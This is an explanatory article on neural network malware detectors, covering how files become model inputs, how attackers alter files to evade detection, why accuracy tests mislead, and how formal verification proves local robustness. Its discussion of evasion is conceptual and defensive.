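# Verifying neural network malware detectors: why it is harder than testing their accuracy

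## How neural malware detectors read a file and how attackers change one

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, encrypting a victim's disk for ransom, recording passwords or taking over a machine. Antivirus products have long relied on signatures, which are hand-written rules that match known malicious files. Signatures rarely catch new programs, even ones that work much like old ones, so researchers and security companies have added machine learning. A neural network malware detector is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights using a large collection of files already labeled malicious or harmless. The trained network takes a new file in numerical form and outputs a score, and the detector classifies the file as malicious if the score is above a chosen threshold.

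These detectors do well on test files, but an attacker can often make a small change to a malicious file that leaves its behaviour intact and gets it classified as harmless. This is called evasion, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Verification tries to prove mathematically that no change within a stated set alters the detector's verdict. Researchers first identified adversarial examples in computer vision, where the input is a picture. Program files differ from pictures in ways that affect both what an attacker can do and what a proof has to cover.

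### Static and dynamic analysis

Dynamic analysis runs a suspicious program in a sandbox, a sealed environment such as a virtual machine, and records which system functions the program calls, which files it changes and which network addresses it contacts. Malware cannot easily hide its harmful code while that code is running. But the method takes time and equipment, and Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) described two further problems in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. Some malware checks for signs of observation and changes its behaviour when it finds them. The sandbox may also differ from the machines the malware targets, in which case the malware may behave differently than it would on a victim's machine.

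Static analysis examines a file without running it, which is safe as well as faster and cheaper than running it. Malware authors can hide a program's real content from static analysis by packing it, that is, compressing or encrypting it inside a wrapper that restores it only at run time. A static tool then has little to examine. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) nevertheless describes static analysis as widely used because of its speed and low cost. A static detector is a model that judges a file from its contents alone.

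### One program, three kinds of input

A small Windows program might consist of 65,536 bytes, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The bytes are arranged in the Portable Executable (PE) format, which Windows uses for programs. Headers near the front describe the rest of the file, and the sections after them hold the program's code, data, and resources such as icons. An import table lists the functions the program uses from Windows libraries, such as those for opening a file or a network connection. When a user starts the program, the Windows loader brings the necessary parts into memory and fills in the addresses of the imported functions.

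A 2002 article in MSDN Magazine, Microsoft's journal for programmers, described two features of the PE format that help attackers. Windows ignores section names, which exist only for human readers. It also may not load some of a file's contents into memory, such as debugging information at the end. A PE file therefore has room for bytes that don't affect what the program does but that a static detector may still take into account.

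The oldest way to give such a file to a network is as a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that separate software computes. The most common recipe comes from EMBER, a series of public datasets for malware research. *RawMal-TF* (2025), a dataset paper that reuses this recipe, sorts the features into header fields, counts of byte values, properties of the sections, text strings and imported functions. One typical entry is the entropy of the file, a measure of how evenly it uses the 256 possible byte values:

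H = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes with value i. Entropy is 0 for a file that repeats a single byte and 8 for one that uses all values equally often. *Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026) analysed a collection in which the entropy of harmless programs clustered around 5.8 to 6.3. Compression and encryption push a file's entropy towards 8.

Names, such as those of functions, have no natural numerical value, so the software hashes them. A fixed formula assigns each name to one of a limited number of slots in the vector, and unrelated names can land in the same slot. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third version of the recipe, which turns any PE file, whatever its size, into 2,568 numbers. The second version produced 2,381.

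In *Malware Images*, Nataraj, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2011) proposed drawing a file as a byteplot, a greyscale image in which each byte is one pixel, with 0 as black and 255 as white. The pixels are laid out row by row, and the width of the image depends on the size of the file. At a width of 256 pixels, the example program fills a square of 256 by 256. Its first two pixels have the grey values 77 and 90, because every PE file begins with the letters "MZ". Nataraj and colleagues observed that malware of the same family often produces images with similar layout and texture, and they sorted 9,458 samples from 25 families with 98% accuracy without running or disassembling any of them. Image recognition networks usually need images of one size, so researchers first shrink or stretch the byteplots, which complicates any guarantee about the original file.

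A raw-byte detector takes the byte sequence itself, which for the example program is 65,536 numbers in their original order. Raff and colleagues built an early one, MalConv, which could process files of about two million bytes. Its first layer replaces each byte value with a short list of numbers that the network learns in training, because byte values are codes, not quantities. The value 77 may be a letter, part of a machine instruction or a pixel in an icon, depending on where it appears, and it is no closer in meaning to 78 than to 200. Next, 128 filters, each responding to some pattern, pass over the file in 500-byte windows, which makes 131 full windows for the example program. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response in the whole file, and the final layers turn those responses into a verdict.

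Raff and colleagues chose this design because a PE file has no fixed order. Its headers point to everything else, so large blocks can be moved without changing the file's meaning, as long as the pointers are updated to match. Newer raw-byte detectors use transformers, the type of network behind large language models, which can relate distant parts of a sequence. Eljamal and Hendawi trained one and compared it with earlier designs on the first 50,000 bytes of each file. With that limit, the last 15,536 bytes of the example program would not affect the verdict.

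### Detecting malware and naming its family

Malware classification can mean two tasks. Detection separates malicious files from harmless ones. Family classification takes a file already known to be malicious and assigns it to a family, a group of programs that share behaviour and often a code base. An analyst who knows the family can tell what the program probably does, how it spreads and sometimes who wrote it.

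Naming the family is usually much harder. Joyce and colleagues found 6,787 families among the malware in *EMBER2024*. Twelve of those families made up about a third of all the malicious files, while 3,124 had five files or fewer. Their baseline detector caught 94.48% of malicious files at a setting that raised false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. Their baseline family classifier, which had to choose among 2,358 names, was right 67.97% of the time. (Both baselines were collections of decision trees, a simpler kind of model than a neural network.)

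The distinction affects how useful a proof is. *Case Study* (Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) applied verification to detectors that use feature vectors and to family classifiers that use byteplots. The byteplots came from Malimg, a collection of 9,339 images from 25 malware families, with no harmless files. A classifier trained on Malimg therefore cannot label a file harmless. A proof that its answer stays the same shows that an altered file keeps its family name, which is useful to an analyst but does not directly address evasion.

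### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

An attacker starts with a working malicious program that a detector flags, and wants a version that does the same damage but that the detector classifies as harmless. The two versions need not resemble each other. Gimenez and colleagues contrast this with altering pictures. If a fraudulent e-mail carries a bank's logo, the sender can alter the logo to get past a spam filter, but only slightly, because the recipient must still recognise it. The victim of malware never looks at the program's bytes, so an attacker can even double the file's length as long as the program still runs.

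Attackers differ in what they know. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) divides this knowledge into four items: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. An attacker with full access has all four and can calculate how the score responds to a small change in each input. An attacker with only query access submits altered files, observes the verdicts or scores and keeps the alterations that help. An attacker with no access can train a substitute detector and hope that files that deceive it also deceive the target. Papers define "black-box" differently. For Gimenez and colleagues, it means that the attacker can obtain the detector's outputs, while for Pierazzi and colleagues, it means that the attacker knows nothing about the target beyond the general kind of features it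 uses.

Pierazzi and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the attacker had full access, following Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a defence should hold even if the enemy knows its design. A proof that no input in a set changes the verdict meets that standard, because it holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how cleverly they search the set.

The simplest functionality-preserving edits, meaning those that leave a program working, add content: extra sections, text that nothing refers to, or calls to system functions that have no effect. Gimenez and colleagues note that off-the-shelf tools can add sections automatically, and that some form of padding can shift almost any feature that static analysis collects. Other edits overwrite fields that Windows does not use, such as section names. The hardest edits rewrite the code, for example by reordering its functions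 and correcting the addresses, or by replacing one system call with an equivalent one.

Some of these edits are harder to make than others. Removing an imported function generally requires the program's source code, which a criminal who rents malware from its developer may not have. Gimenez and colleagues base their defence on the fact that removing content from a program is harder than adding it. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers check an edit by running the original and altered versions through the same tests and comparing the results.

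### From files to numbers and back

Pierazzi and colleagues give the relation between files and inputs a precise form. The problem space Z contains the actual objects, here program files. The feature space X contains lists of n numbers. A feature map φ takes each file z to its input vector x:

φ : Z → X ⊆ ℝⁿ, with φ(z) = x

The network takes only the feature vector x as input, but the attacker has to deliver a file z. For most static features, the map from files to vectors has no inverse. Different files can share a vector, because two files with the same bytes in a different order have identical byte counts and entropy. Many vectors also correspond to no file. For example, no program has 3.5 sections. Nor can a program have an entropy of 0 and varied byte values, because the byte counts determine the entropy.

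Byteplots and raw sequences come closer to being reversible, since each pixel or position stands for one byte unless the image is resized or the file is cut short. But few byte sequences are working programs, so a modified file may not run. For example, brightening every pixel of a byteplot by one grey level leaves the picture looking the same but changes every byte of the file. The opening "MZ" becomes "N[", and Windows no longer accepts the file as a program.

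Real edits also change many inputs at once. Suppose a quarter of the example program, 16,384 of its 65,536 bytes, consists of zeros. An attacker adds another 16,384 zeros where they don't break the program. The file grows to 81,920 bytes, the share of zeros rises from 25% to 40%, and the share of every other byte value falls by a fifth. The edit therefore changes the file size, the entropy and the entire table of byte shares, and it may also change the number or sizes of the sections. In a byteplot 256 pixels wide, inserting this block near the front moves everything after it down 64 rows.

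Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended part of such a change its side-effect features. An attacker may want to move the vector x by an amount δ, perhaps to make it appear that the program uses some innocuous system function. To add a call to that function, however, the attacker must also supply valid parameters and whatever other code the call depends on. With T for the edit, the result is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

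where η collects everything that had to change for the file to keep working. The attacker usually cannot calculate η beforehand, and it may help the evasion or spoil it. An attack that succeeds on paper, in feature space, may therefore have no counterpart among real files.

### Measuring accuracy and robustness

Ordinary tests compare verdicts with labels. Let TP be the number of malicious files that the detector flags (true positives) and FN the number that it misses (false negatives). Let TN be the number of harmless files that it passes (true negatives) and FP the number that it flags by mistake (false positives). Then:

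accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Eljamal and Hendawi tested their detector on 17,211 malicious and 13,022 harmless files. It flagged 16,966 of the malicious files and missed 245, a recall of 98.58%. It raised 253 false alarms, a false positive rate of 1.94%. It classified 29,735 of the 30,233 files correctly, an accuracy of 98.35%. Error rates for particular kinds of file can differ greatly from these averages. Among files with an entropy between 7 and 8, the false positive rate was 14.24%.

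Lowering a detector's threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms, so a recall figure means little without the matching false positive rate. Joyce and colleagues fixed that rate at 1% for their headline result, and they say many practical uses need a rate below 0.1%.

All of these measures concern files as they are. Robustness concerns the altered inputs around each file, and it needs a definition of "around". The perturbation set S(x) is the set of altered inputs over which someone claims a guarantee for the sample x. Most verification work defines it by a distance, usually the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change in any single input:

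‖x − x′‖∞ = maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

S(x) = { x′ : ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε }

The number ε (epsilon) determines the size of the set. Between the vectors (3, 10, 7) and (4, 10, 5), the individual changes are 1, 0 and 2, and the L-infinity distance is the largest of these, 2. The L0 distance is the number of inputs that changed, also 2, and the L2 distance is the straight-line length, √5 or about 2.24. Another measure for byte sequences is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Inserting one byte at the front of a file gives an edit distance of 1, although it shifts every later byte and may change the value at nearly every position.

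An L-infinity set is a box in which each input value may move by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. Robinette and colleagues shrank their byteplots to 64 by 64 pixels and, in one experiment, let each of the 4,096 pixels move by up to two grey levels. Even if only whole grey levels count, a single image can have as many as 5⁴⁰⁹⁶ variants, a number with 2,863 digits. Testing them all is impossible, so a guarantee over the whole box requires a proof. For feature vectors, where one entry may range from 0 to 1 and another into the billions, Robinette and colleagues set ε as a percentage of each feature's range.

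With the set in place, local robustness has a short definition. A classifier f is locally robust at a sample x with true label y if

f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x)

The property is local because it concerns only the surroundings of one sample, so proving it for that sample does not prove it for the next file. Its relevance also depends on how well the set S(x) matches real edits, and a box matches them badly. A box that lets each byte share in the example program move by one percentage point excludes the file with the added zeros, whose share of zeros rose by fifteen points. It also includes vectors in which all 256 shares rise together, which no file can produce because the shares always add up to 100%. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with yes-or-no features, such as whether a file has a debug section, because a change of 0.1% in such an entry corresponds to nothing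 in the file.

An alternative is to define the set by the attacker's edits instead of by distance. If M is the collection of edits that the attacker can perform, the set becomes

S(z) = { φ(T(z)) : T in M }

This is close to the approach of Gimenez and colleagues, who place no limit on the size of a change. It matches the threat far better, but such a set has no simple geometric shape, and the guarantee does not cover edits outside M.

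The usual summary figure for a whole test set is certified robust accuracy (CRA). For N samples xᵢ with true labels yᵢ,

CRA = (number of samples with a proof that f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in S(xᵢ)) / N

Each sample belongs to its own perturbation set, at distance zero, so a sample that the classifier gets wrong before any alteration counts as a failure. CRA therefore cannot exceed ordinary accuracy on the same samples. The verifier, the program that searches for the proof, may also run out of time or precision and return no answer, which also counts as a failure. Suppose a classifier gets 1 of 100 unaltered samples wrong, and the verifier finds damaging alterations for 4 more and reaches no answer on 3. The CRA is 92%, while the share of samples that are locally robust is between 92% and 95%.

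CRA also gives equal weight to mistakes in both directions. An attacker trying to evade detection needs a malicious file to be classified as harmless, and gains nothing when an altered harmless file is flagged as malicious. Robinette and colleagues certified their detectors on 100 samples drawn in proportion to the dataset, in which 43% of the files were malicious. More than half of the samples behind each of those percentages were therefore harmless.

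## What accuracy tests show and what they leave out

Once someone has labeled the test files, measuring accuracy only requires running the network once on each file. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found that scoring one program statically typically takes 7 to 15 milliseconds. At that speed, a test on 10,000 files takes less than three minutes.

### An average over files

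Accuracy is an average, and its margin of error follows from a standard formula. If the test files are random draws from a larger population, the accuracy on that population lies, with 95% confidence, within about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / N )

of the measured accuracy p, where N is the number of test files. For p = 0.99 and N = 10,000 this comes to 0.00195, or about 0.2 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 98.8% and 99.2%. The formula contains neither the size of the network nor the number of possible files. Ten thousand files give the same margin whether the input is a vector of 2,381 numbers or a sequence of two million bytes.

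### A claim about every point in a set

A network is locally robust around a sample only if it correctly classifies every point in the sample's perturbation set, so testing random points can disprove robustness but can't prove it. Robinette and colleagues first classified 500 random points from each sample's perturbation set. A single error showed that the network was not robust there. If the network classified all 500 correctly, the verifier still had to attempt a proof.

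Passing 500 random tests justifies a weaker, statistical conclusion. If the network misclassified 0.6% of the set, 500 random draws would all miss the misclassified variants only about 5% of the time, because 0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the network misclassifies less than 0.6% of the set. But the small byteplots described earlier have up to 5⁴⁰⁹⁶ variants each, so 0.6% of the set can still be a 2,861-digit number of variants, any one of which is enough for an attacker.

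Attackers can also choose their changes deliberately instead of at random. Suppose a very simple detector multiplies each of the 4,096 pixel values by either +1 or −1 and adds up the results, and a malicious file scores 1,000 points above the threshold. If every pixel moves by a random amount of up to two grey levels, the changes mostly cancel out and the total typically shifts by about 74 points, so a random test would practically never find a failure. An attacker who knows the signs can lower the score by 1,002 points by shifting 501 pixels two levels each in the right direction, and the file then passes as harmless. A neural network is more complicated, but its layers consist largely of such weighted sums.

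High accuracy does not imply robustness. Suppose a detector with 99% accuracy is modified to label as harmless any file that ends in a particular sequence of 16 random bytes. Almost certainly no test file ends in that sequence, so the measured accuracy stays at 99%. But anyone who knows the sequence can append it to any malicious program and evade detection.

Stability does not imply accuracy either. A detector that labels every file malicious never changes its verdict, whatever the attacker does, but it is wrong about every harmless file. Local robustness also requires the correct label, so this detector is not locally robust on harmless files. On a test set in which 43% of the files are malicious, its accuracy and CRA would both be 43%.

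### Rare malware and false alarms

Even as a measure of performance on unaltered files, accuracy is easy to misread. Suppose a company's computers receive one million files, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are malicious. A detector with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 990 of the malicious files and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless files, which makes 9,990 false alarms. Its accuracy is 99%, but few of its alerts concern malware. The share that do is called precision:

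precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 990 / 10,980 ≈ 9%

A program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.9% on the same files.

On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, the same detector would have a precision of 99%, even though its recall and false positive rate would be unchanged. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) call an unrealistic mix "spatial bias" in *TESSERACT*. In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) showed that as they removed harmless apps from a test set of Android apps, precision rose and recall stayed about the same.

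False alarms take time to check. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, the 10,980 alerts above would take about 137 days. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave 999 false alarms and raise precision to about 50%. But the right share of malware for a test is often uncertain. Kan and colleagues settled on 10% for Android after comparing several estimates, and found no comprehensive evidence of the share among Windows programs.

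Researchers often report the ROC AUC, which does not depend on the mix of malicious and harmless files in the test set. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But it summarises performance at all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so it can be high for a detector that fails at the thresholds used in practice.

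An experiment by Canale shows how large the gap can be. He trained MalConv, the raw-byte detector introduced earlier, on a collection of 184,103 Windows files. When the harmless test programs came from the same compilers and build tools as the training programs, the ROC AUC was 0.999993, and recall was 99.92% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. He then removed one family of build tools from the training data and tested on harmless programs made with it. The ROC AUC fell only to 0.958, but the detector caught no malware at any false positive rate of 1% or lower. It had given 18% of the unfamiliar harmless programs a score above 0.999, so any threshold high enough to let them through also let the malware through. A decision-tree model that used structural features still had a recall of 99.2%. MalConv had apparently learned to treat familiar build tools as a sign of harmless software.

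### Testing on files from the future

A detector in use must classify files that did not exist when its developers trained it, because malware authors release new families and change old ones, and ordinary software changes too. This is known as concept drift. If testers split a collection at random, older and newer variants of the same family end up in both the training and test sets, so the detector only has to recognise relatives of files it was trained on. Pendlebury and colleagues call this temporal bias.

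Kan and colleagues measured the effect on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They tested Drebin, a linear classifier, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. They scored both with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detectors Drebin and DeepDrebin scored 0.85 and 0.84 with random splits. When Kan and colleagues trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next four years, they scored 0.47 and 0.36. Both scored 0.98 with random splits when 90% of the apps in training and testing were malware, so most of their apparent success came from the design of the test.

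Regular retraining recovered much of the loss. Without updates, the F1 score averaged 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for DeepDrebin over the 48 test months. Retraining every month on all the new apps raised the averages to 0.79 and 0.82, but required labels for 201,490 apps. Labeling only the 1% of apps each detector was least certain about, 1,993 in all, gave averages of 0.63 and 0.65.

Drift is weaker among Windows programs. Kan and colleagues trained a decision-tree model on three months of files from the first two EMBER datasets, and its F1 score averaged 0.80 over the next 21 months. Much of the decline came at the start of 2018, where one dataset ends and the other begins. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) also reports a break in the data at that point. EMBER's creators deliberately put more elusive malware into the 2018 edition, so part of the decline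 reflects how they chose the files.

Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues avoided that problem in *BODMAS* by testing older detectors on a new collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows files. The malware dates from August 2019 to September 2020. The detectors came from EMBER and from SOREL-20M, a collection of nearly 20 million files from 2017 to 2019. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1% on its own validation files, then tested the detector on each month of the new collection. Robinette and colleagues later used the new collection for their proofs on feature vectors.

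| Detector | F1 on its own validation files | F1, October 2019 | F1, September 2020 | Highest monthly false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER decision trees | 98.6% | 94.9% | 92.1% | 0.18% |
| SOREL-20M decision trees | 98.8% | 97.7% | 95.7% | 4.82% |
| SOREL-20M neural network | 98.0% | 94.8% | 82.9% | 6.68% |

The decline was uneven. The neural network's score recovered to 97.3% in April 2020, then fell to its lowest in September. Its false positive rate peaked in February 2020, when a million harmless files would have caused 66,800 false alarms instead of the intended 1,000. Harmless software evidently drifts too. The neural network did worse than the decision trees from the same collection, but Yang and colleagues used it as released, without trying to tune it.

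Scores also fall over time in tests on more recent files. *AsmRAG* (2026) divides a test set from June 2023 to December 2024 into four successive parts. From the first part to the last, the F1 score fell from 0.948 to 0.905 for a model using EMBER features and from 0.932 to 0.898 for an image network.

Ordering files by time requires reliable dates, which are hard to get. Every PE file has a field for its compilation time, but nothing ensures that it is accurate. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, compared this field with the date on which each of 2.9 million files first reached VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. The two dates often disagreed, and about as often for harmless files as for malicious ones. One innocent cause is that some developers replace the time with a fixed marker so that repeated builds give identical files. Raff and Kapoor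 also trained models to estimate the first-seen date from a file's contents, but none could put files in a useful order. Researchers without access to a service like VirusTotal therefore struggle to run a time-ordered test. Even the VirusTotal date is only the latest possible date of origin, since a program may circulate for months before anyone submits it.

Keeping a detector up to date does not by itself protect it against deliberate evasion. In the three-year tests in *REPLICANT* (2026), no earlier method improved both performance over time and resistance to attack.

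### EMBER2024 and its challenge set

Joyce and colleagues designed *EMBER2024* to support time-ordered tests. They collected the same number of files in each of 64 weeks, discarded near-duplicates within each week, trained on the first 52 weeks and tested on the last 12. Half of the 606,000 test files are malicious. Their baseline detector had a ROC AUC of 0.997, about the same as the baselines for older collections, and they concluded that it performs well despite a few weeks of drift.

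Joyce and colleagues also assembled a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had missed at first. In another scan at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each file. They mixed the challenge files with the 303,000 harmless files from the test set and measured the PR AUC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the same as the share of malware, here 0.02. The baseline scored 0.57, compared with 0.997 on the ordinary test set.

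Precision falls when malicious files make up 2% of the total instead of half, so the rarity of malware in this mixture explains some of the drop, but not all of it. Joyce and colleagues also mixed the same harmless files with 2,709 malicious files from 75 families absent from the training set. Malware made up only 0.9% of that mixture, yet the baseline scored 0.90. New families were harder for the baseline to detect than familiar ones, and the challenge files were much harder than either.

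The difficulty also varied by file type. Separate detectors for each type scored 0.85 on challenge files written for Microsoft's .NET platform, 0.47 on 64-bit Windows programs and 0.24 on Android apps. An overall accuracy figure does not show these differences. The makers of the challenge files also could not test them against the baseline, because Joyce and colleagues built it afterwards. The score of 0.57 is an average over malware that had evaded other products, and a search for weaknesses in the baseline itself could produce a lower score.

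The way files are labeled limits what these scores can show. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it and as harmless if none did after at least 30 days. They discarded the files in between, which are probably harder to classify. Malware that every product still missed in the later scan would be labeled harmless, so a detector that correctly flagged it would be scored as wrong.

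### Images compared with computed features

Accuracy also depends on the form in which a network receives a file. In *Malware Detection with CNNs on Entropy and Greyscale Images*, Darton (2026) compared several forms on 201,549 Windows files, 57% of them malicious. He trained decision-tree models on computed features, and image-recognition networks on ordinary byteplots and on entropy images, in which brightness shows the entropy of each 32-byte stretch of the file. The table gives the model with the highest ROC AUC for each form.

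| Input | Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed features | CatBoost (decision trees) | 94.1% | 98.3% | 91.3% | 0.990 |
| Entropy image | EfficientNet-B0 | 88.9% | 95.4% | 84.8% | 0.954 |
| Byteplot | ResNet-18 | 85.4% | 94.3% | 79.5% | 0.937 |

The byteplot network missed about a fifth of the malware, more than twice as much as the feature model. The pictures contained only the first 65,536 bytes of each file, which may have hurt the image networks on longer programs. Darton kept files with the same list of imported functions on the same side of the split, which prevents some close relatives from appearing on both sides, but he did not order the files by time. The precision figures also depend on the large share of malware in the test data. They imply a false positive rate of about 2% for the feature model. With the 0.1% share of malware in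 the earlier example, that model would raise about 21,000 false alarms and 913 correct ones, and its precision would drop from 98% to about 4%.

Accuracy figures for malware images are often higher, at 97% to 99%, but most measure how well a classifier names the malware's family. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) examined ten image collections and found that many test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. Creators of such collections usually remove repeated files, but two different files can produce the same image. In one collection of over a million Windows programs, each drawn as a 256-by-256-pixel byteplot, 17,317 images belonged to groups of identical images that included both malware and harmless software. A classifier given only the images cannot label every program in such a group correctly.

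Larson and Leach then retrained image networks on seven of the collections, with near-duplicates removed. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five of them. On Malimg, which Robinette and colleagues used for their proofs on images, about a third of the test images had a near-duplicate in training, yet accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.1%, which is within the margin of error. Scores on Malimg are therefore high mainly because the task is easy, not because of duplicates. A decision-tree model that saw each image as a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels still named the right family 98.4% of the time.

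MOTIF, a collection whose family names come from published threat reports, is much harder. On the same 2,964 files, a decision-tree model using computed features was right 73.9% of the time and an image network 63.6%. When Larson and Leach trained an image network on MOTIF files that had appeared by January 2020 and tested it on later ones, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 45.4% for random splits of the same size. The drop reflects both the newer malware and the smaller number of near-duplicates in the time-ordered split. *A Comprehensive Study on Learning-Based PE Malware Family Classification Methods* (2021) had already reported that none of the methods it covers had an F1 score above 45% on Windows malware from after a period of drift.

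Larson and Leach also tested whether the networks depended on the width of the image, which is an arbitrary choice. They trained networks on byteplots of one width and tested them on the same programs drawn at another, which moved the row breaks but changed no bytes. Average accuracy dropped from 96.8% to 76.3% on one collection and from 63.8% to 30.7% on MOTIF. Training a single network on several widths at once removed the problem, and that network was slightly more accurate at each width than the networks trained on that width alone.

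## Proofs for detectors that use feature vectors

A proof of local robustness has to cover every point in a perturbation set at once. A verifier therefore calculates how far the detector's score can fall within the set, which takes one line for the simplest detectors.

### Linear detectors

A linear detector multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If it has two outputs, one score for "malicious" and one for "harmless", the quantity to watch is the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the score of the other. The verdict is correct as long as the margin is positive. For a linear detector with n features, the margin at a sample x is

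m(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where b is a constant. Suppose that each feature i may move by up to rᵢ in either direction, so that the perturbation set is a box with half-width rᵢ for that feature. The most damaging change lowers every feature that has a positive weight and raises every feature that has a negative one, each by its full half-width. Feature i then reduces the margin by |wᵢ|rᵢ, and

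worst margin = m(x) − Σ |wᵢ| rᵢ

Whether a sample is robust can depend on which features the attacker can alter. For example, a detector might have three features, with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and give a sample a margin of 1.2. If every feature may move by up to 0.3 in either direction, the margin can fall by (2 + 1 + 0.5) × 0.3 = 1.05, to 0.15, so the verdict holds. If every feature may move by up to 0.4, the margin can fall by 1.4, to −0.2, and the verdict can change. But if the attacker cannot alter the second feature, the same limit of 0.4 means the margin can fall by only (2 + 0.5) × 0.4 = 1.0, to 0.2, and the verdict holds.

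The formula is exact, so the result is never "unknown". Its worst point is a corner of the box, and if the result is negative, that corner is a counterexample. The formula also shows why long feature vectors are hard to defend, since the losses from individual features add up. If each of 2,381 features can lower the margin by 0.001, together they can lower it by about 2.4.

### Networks with ReLU units

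Most networks that people try to verify have hidden units that calculate a weighted sum z of their inputs and then apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit is active and outputs z when z is positive, and is inactive and outputs 0 when z is negative. If z keeps the same sign throughout the box, the unit is linear there, and the method for linear detectors still works. The proof is harder when z can take either sign within the box.

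Consider a unit whose z can lie anywhere from −1 to 2. Its graph runs flat from −1 to 0 and then rises to a height of 2. The verifier can replace this bent line with the smallest triangle that contains it, which has its corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). Three inequalities describe the triangle, with y for the unit's output:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ⅔(z + 1)

For a general range from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the last inequality becomes y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The triangle is an over-approximation. In the example above, the unit outputs 0 at z = 0, but the triangle allows any output up to ⅔. If the margin is positive even at the worst point the triangle allows, the network is robust. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce that point.

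A network with two hidden units shows the effect. Both depend on the same z, which again ranges from −1 to 2:

a = ReLU(z), b = ReLU(z − 1), margin = a − b + 0.2

Since b is never larger than a, the true worst margin is 0.2. The crudest method bounds each unit separately, with a between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, which gives a worst margin of 0 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.8. But a = 0 and b = 1 can't occur together, because b equals 1 only when z is 2, and then a is also 2. With triangles, the verifier accounts for both units' dependence on z. The upper limit on b is now (z + 1)/3, and the worst case comes at z = 0, where a can be 0 and b can be ⅓. This gives a worst margin of −0.13, which is much closer to the true value but still negative, so it is not a proof.

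Branch and bound completes the proof by splitting the problem at z = 0. When z is at most 0, both units are inactive and the margin is exactly 0.2. When z is between 0 and 2, a equals z, and a tighter triangle limits b to at most z/2, so the margin is at least 0.2 + z/2. Both halves are therefore safe. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting the pieces it cannot settle until it has proved every piece safe or found a counterexample.

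Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe the latest version of a verifier from Vanderbilt University called NNV, which Robinette and colleagues used in an earlier version for their malware proofs. NNV represents the possible values at each layer of a network as a star set, which contains all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Pα ≤ q

Here c is a central point, the v's are directions, and the inequalities Pα ≤ q limit how far a point in the set may be from c in each direction and in which combinations. For a box, each direction corresponds to one feature and each α lies between −1 and 1. A layer's weights change c and the directions but not the inequalities, so this step loses no precision. When a ReLU's input can have either sign, the exact method splits the star set into one part for the active case and one for the inactive case. The approximate method keeps a single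 star set and adds one new α for the unit's output, constrained by the three triangle inequalities. After the last layer, NNV finds the lowest margin in the set by linear programming, which minimises a weighted sum under linear inequalities.

Tumlin and colleagues compared these methods on 40 problems from ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. A commercial library that bounds each unit separately proved none of the 40 properties. The approximate star method proved 19, found counterexamples for 6 and left 15 unknown, in less than a second on average. The exact method proved 17 and also found 6 counterexamples, but it reached its 15-minute limit on the other 17, which in practice is no more informative than returning "unknown".

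### Why exact verification is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explained in *Reluplex* that verification is slow because each ReLU that can be active or inactive doubles the number of cases, so a network with n of them can split into 2ⁿ separate linear problems. Their algorithm, Reluplex, put off each split for as long as possible and was able to ignore many of the units altogether. It proved properties of ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each, when earlier dedicated tools had managed only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

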